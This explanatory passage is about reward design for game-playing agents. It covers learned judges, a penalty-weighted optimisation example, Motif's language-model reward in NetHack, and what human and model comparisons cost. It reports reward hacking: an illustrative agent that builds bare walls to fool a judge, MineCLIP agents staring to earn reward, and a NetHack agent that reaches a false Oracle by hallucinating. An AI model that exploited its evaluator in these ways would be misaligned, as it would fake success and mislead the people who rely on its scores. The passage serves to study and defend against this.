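A test on ordinary builds can easily miss a rare fault in a judge. Suppose an agent makes ordinary houses, which the judge correctly scores at 0.3. In one build out of 1,000, the agent puts up only a bare front wall and looks at it straight on, and the judge wrongly scores this at 1, as if it were a perfect house. The judge scores 99.9 percent of builds correctly, and a test on 200 builds would miss the fault about four times in five.

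Now let the agent train on the judge's score, with a penalty of weight $\lambda$ for drifting away from its starting policy $\pi_0$. For a common form of this penalty (VPT's, with the two policies swapped), the best policy produces each build $x$ with probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

where $r(x)$ is the judge's score.

| Weight of the penalty, $\lambda$ | Share of builds that are bare walls |
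|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% |

The judge is the same in every row of this table. Its accuracy collapses because the agent now mostly makes the one thing the judge gets wrong. The change is abrupt, so a designer who loosens the penalty slightly may see scores rise sharply and mistake this for progress.

The numbers are invented, but MineCLIP's staring agents did earn reward by pointing the camera. A fixed network makes the same mistake every time, so an agent can learn to exploit it. A video of a bare wall might fool some people too, but their mistakes vary from person to person. The usual defence is to retrain the network on new judgements of the agent's latest work.

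### Motif and the false Oracle

The NetHack agent that ate a yellow mould and hallucinated the Oracle shows a different danger, because the fault was in the written check. The agent's extra reward came from the method in *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), which turns a language model's preferences among the game's short text messages into a reward. These messages appear on 10 to 20 percent of NetHack's screens.

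1. The language model Llama 2 reads pairs of messages from recorded games and picks the more promising one, or neither.
2. A small network learns a score $r_\phi$ for each message from these choices, using the same kind of formula as for human comparisons.
3. An agent trains on a weighted sum of the game's own reward and the learned one.

The learned reward for a message is

$$r_{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} r_\phi / N^{\beta} & \text{if } r_\phi \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

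where $N$ counts how often the message has appeared in the episode. Dividing by $N^\beta$ makes repeats worth less, for much the same reason that the diamond schedule pays for each item once. The threshold $\epsilon$ removes low scores, which are mostly noise.

Llama 2 ranked messages such as "The door opens." highly. Opening a door achieves nothing by itself, but it leads to new places, so the learned reward works like a good potential function and guides the agent towards promising states. On tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents with only the success reward and agents with a curiosity bonus never succeeded, while agents with the language model's reward made substantial progress. An agent trained only on the learned reward also scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself.

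Finding the Oracle was the hardest task. Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30 percent, and Dharna and colleagues give 40, but nearly all of these successes were false. Achieving them still took considerable skill, because the agent had to survive thousands of turns until a yellow mould appeared, eat it, and then stay peaceful beside a monster that might attack.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that cause no problems separately can cause them when combined. That description slightly understates the fault in the written check, which was wrong from the start. An agent trained on the check alone explored too poorly to expose the fault.

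Two further experiments support this reading. When the team changed the check to exclude successes during hallucination, the agent still succeeded, though less often, so the learned reward had made exploration easier. The team also reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, and the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. Nobody could have predicted that from the wording, so careful phrasing is a poor safeguard.

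The instructions given to the language model can also set a goal. When the model was told to prefer agents that collect as much gold as possible, the resulting agent collected about twice as much as one trained with neutral instructions. A similar reward for houses would need text for the language model to read, and Minecraft prints no messages about how a house looks. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that models that understand images could work without such messages.

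### What each kind of reward can do, and its price

| Training data | Problem it addresses | Labels | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game events | Exploration, by paying for milestones the agent can recognise on screen | None by hand, but the recordings need an event log | Covers only events that the game records |
| Video and text | Exploration on short tasks, and a missing goal when success is easy to see | None by hand, but hundreds of thousands of narrated clips | Rewards looking like the task |
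| Human comparisons | A missing goal, including matters of taste | In BASALT, about five minutes and nearly $5 each | Too few labels to cover what training produces |
| A language model's comparisons | Exploration, and a missing goal that a sentence can convey | None from people | Depends on the wording and on what the model can see |

Human comparisons are the most direct evidence of whether a house is nice, but so far they have worked least well as a training reward in Minecraft. In the 2022 BASALT competition, the two teams that tried to learn from human comparisons finished slightly below the behavioral cloning baseline, after four days of training on old hardware.

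A vision-language model is cheaper than human judges, but still too expensive to judge every episode. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o cost about an eighth as much as people did. If that ratio held for BASALT's comparisons, judging each of the 1.3 million episodes in a VPT training run would cost roughly $800,000. Motif avoids this cost by using the language model once to judge a fixed set of messages, then using a small network to compute rewards during training. Klissarov and colleagues didn't update the reward during training, so it couldn't adapt to what the agent learned to do.

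Occasional checks by people would cost far less. At BASALT's rates, twenty rounds of 100 comparisons, each on the agent's latest houses, would cost about $10,000 and take about 180 hours. A round of 100 comparisons might miss a new exploit if it is still rare in those houses.
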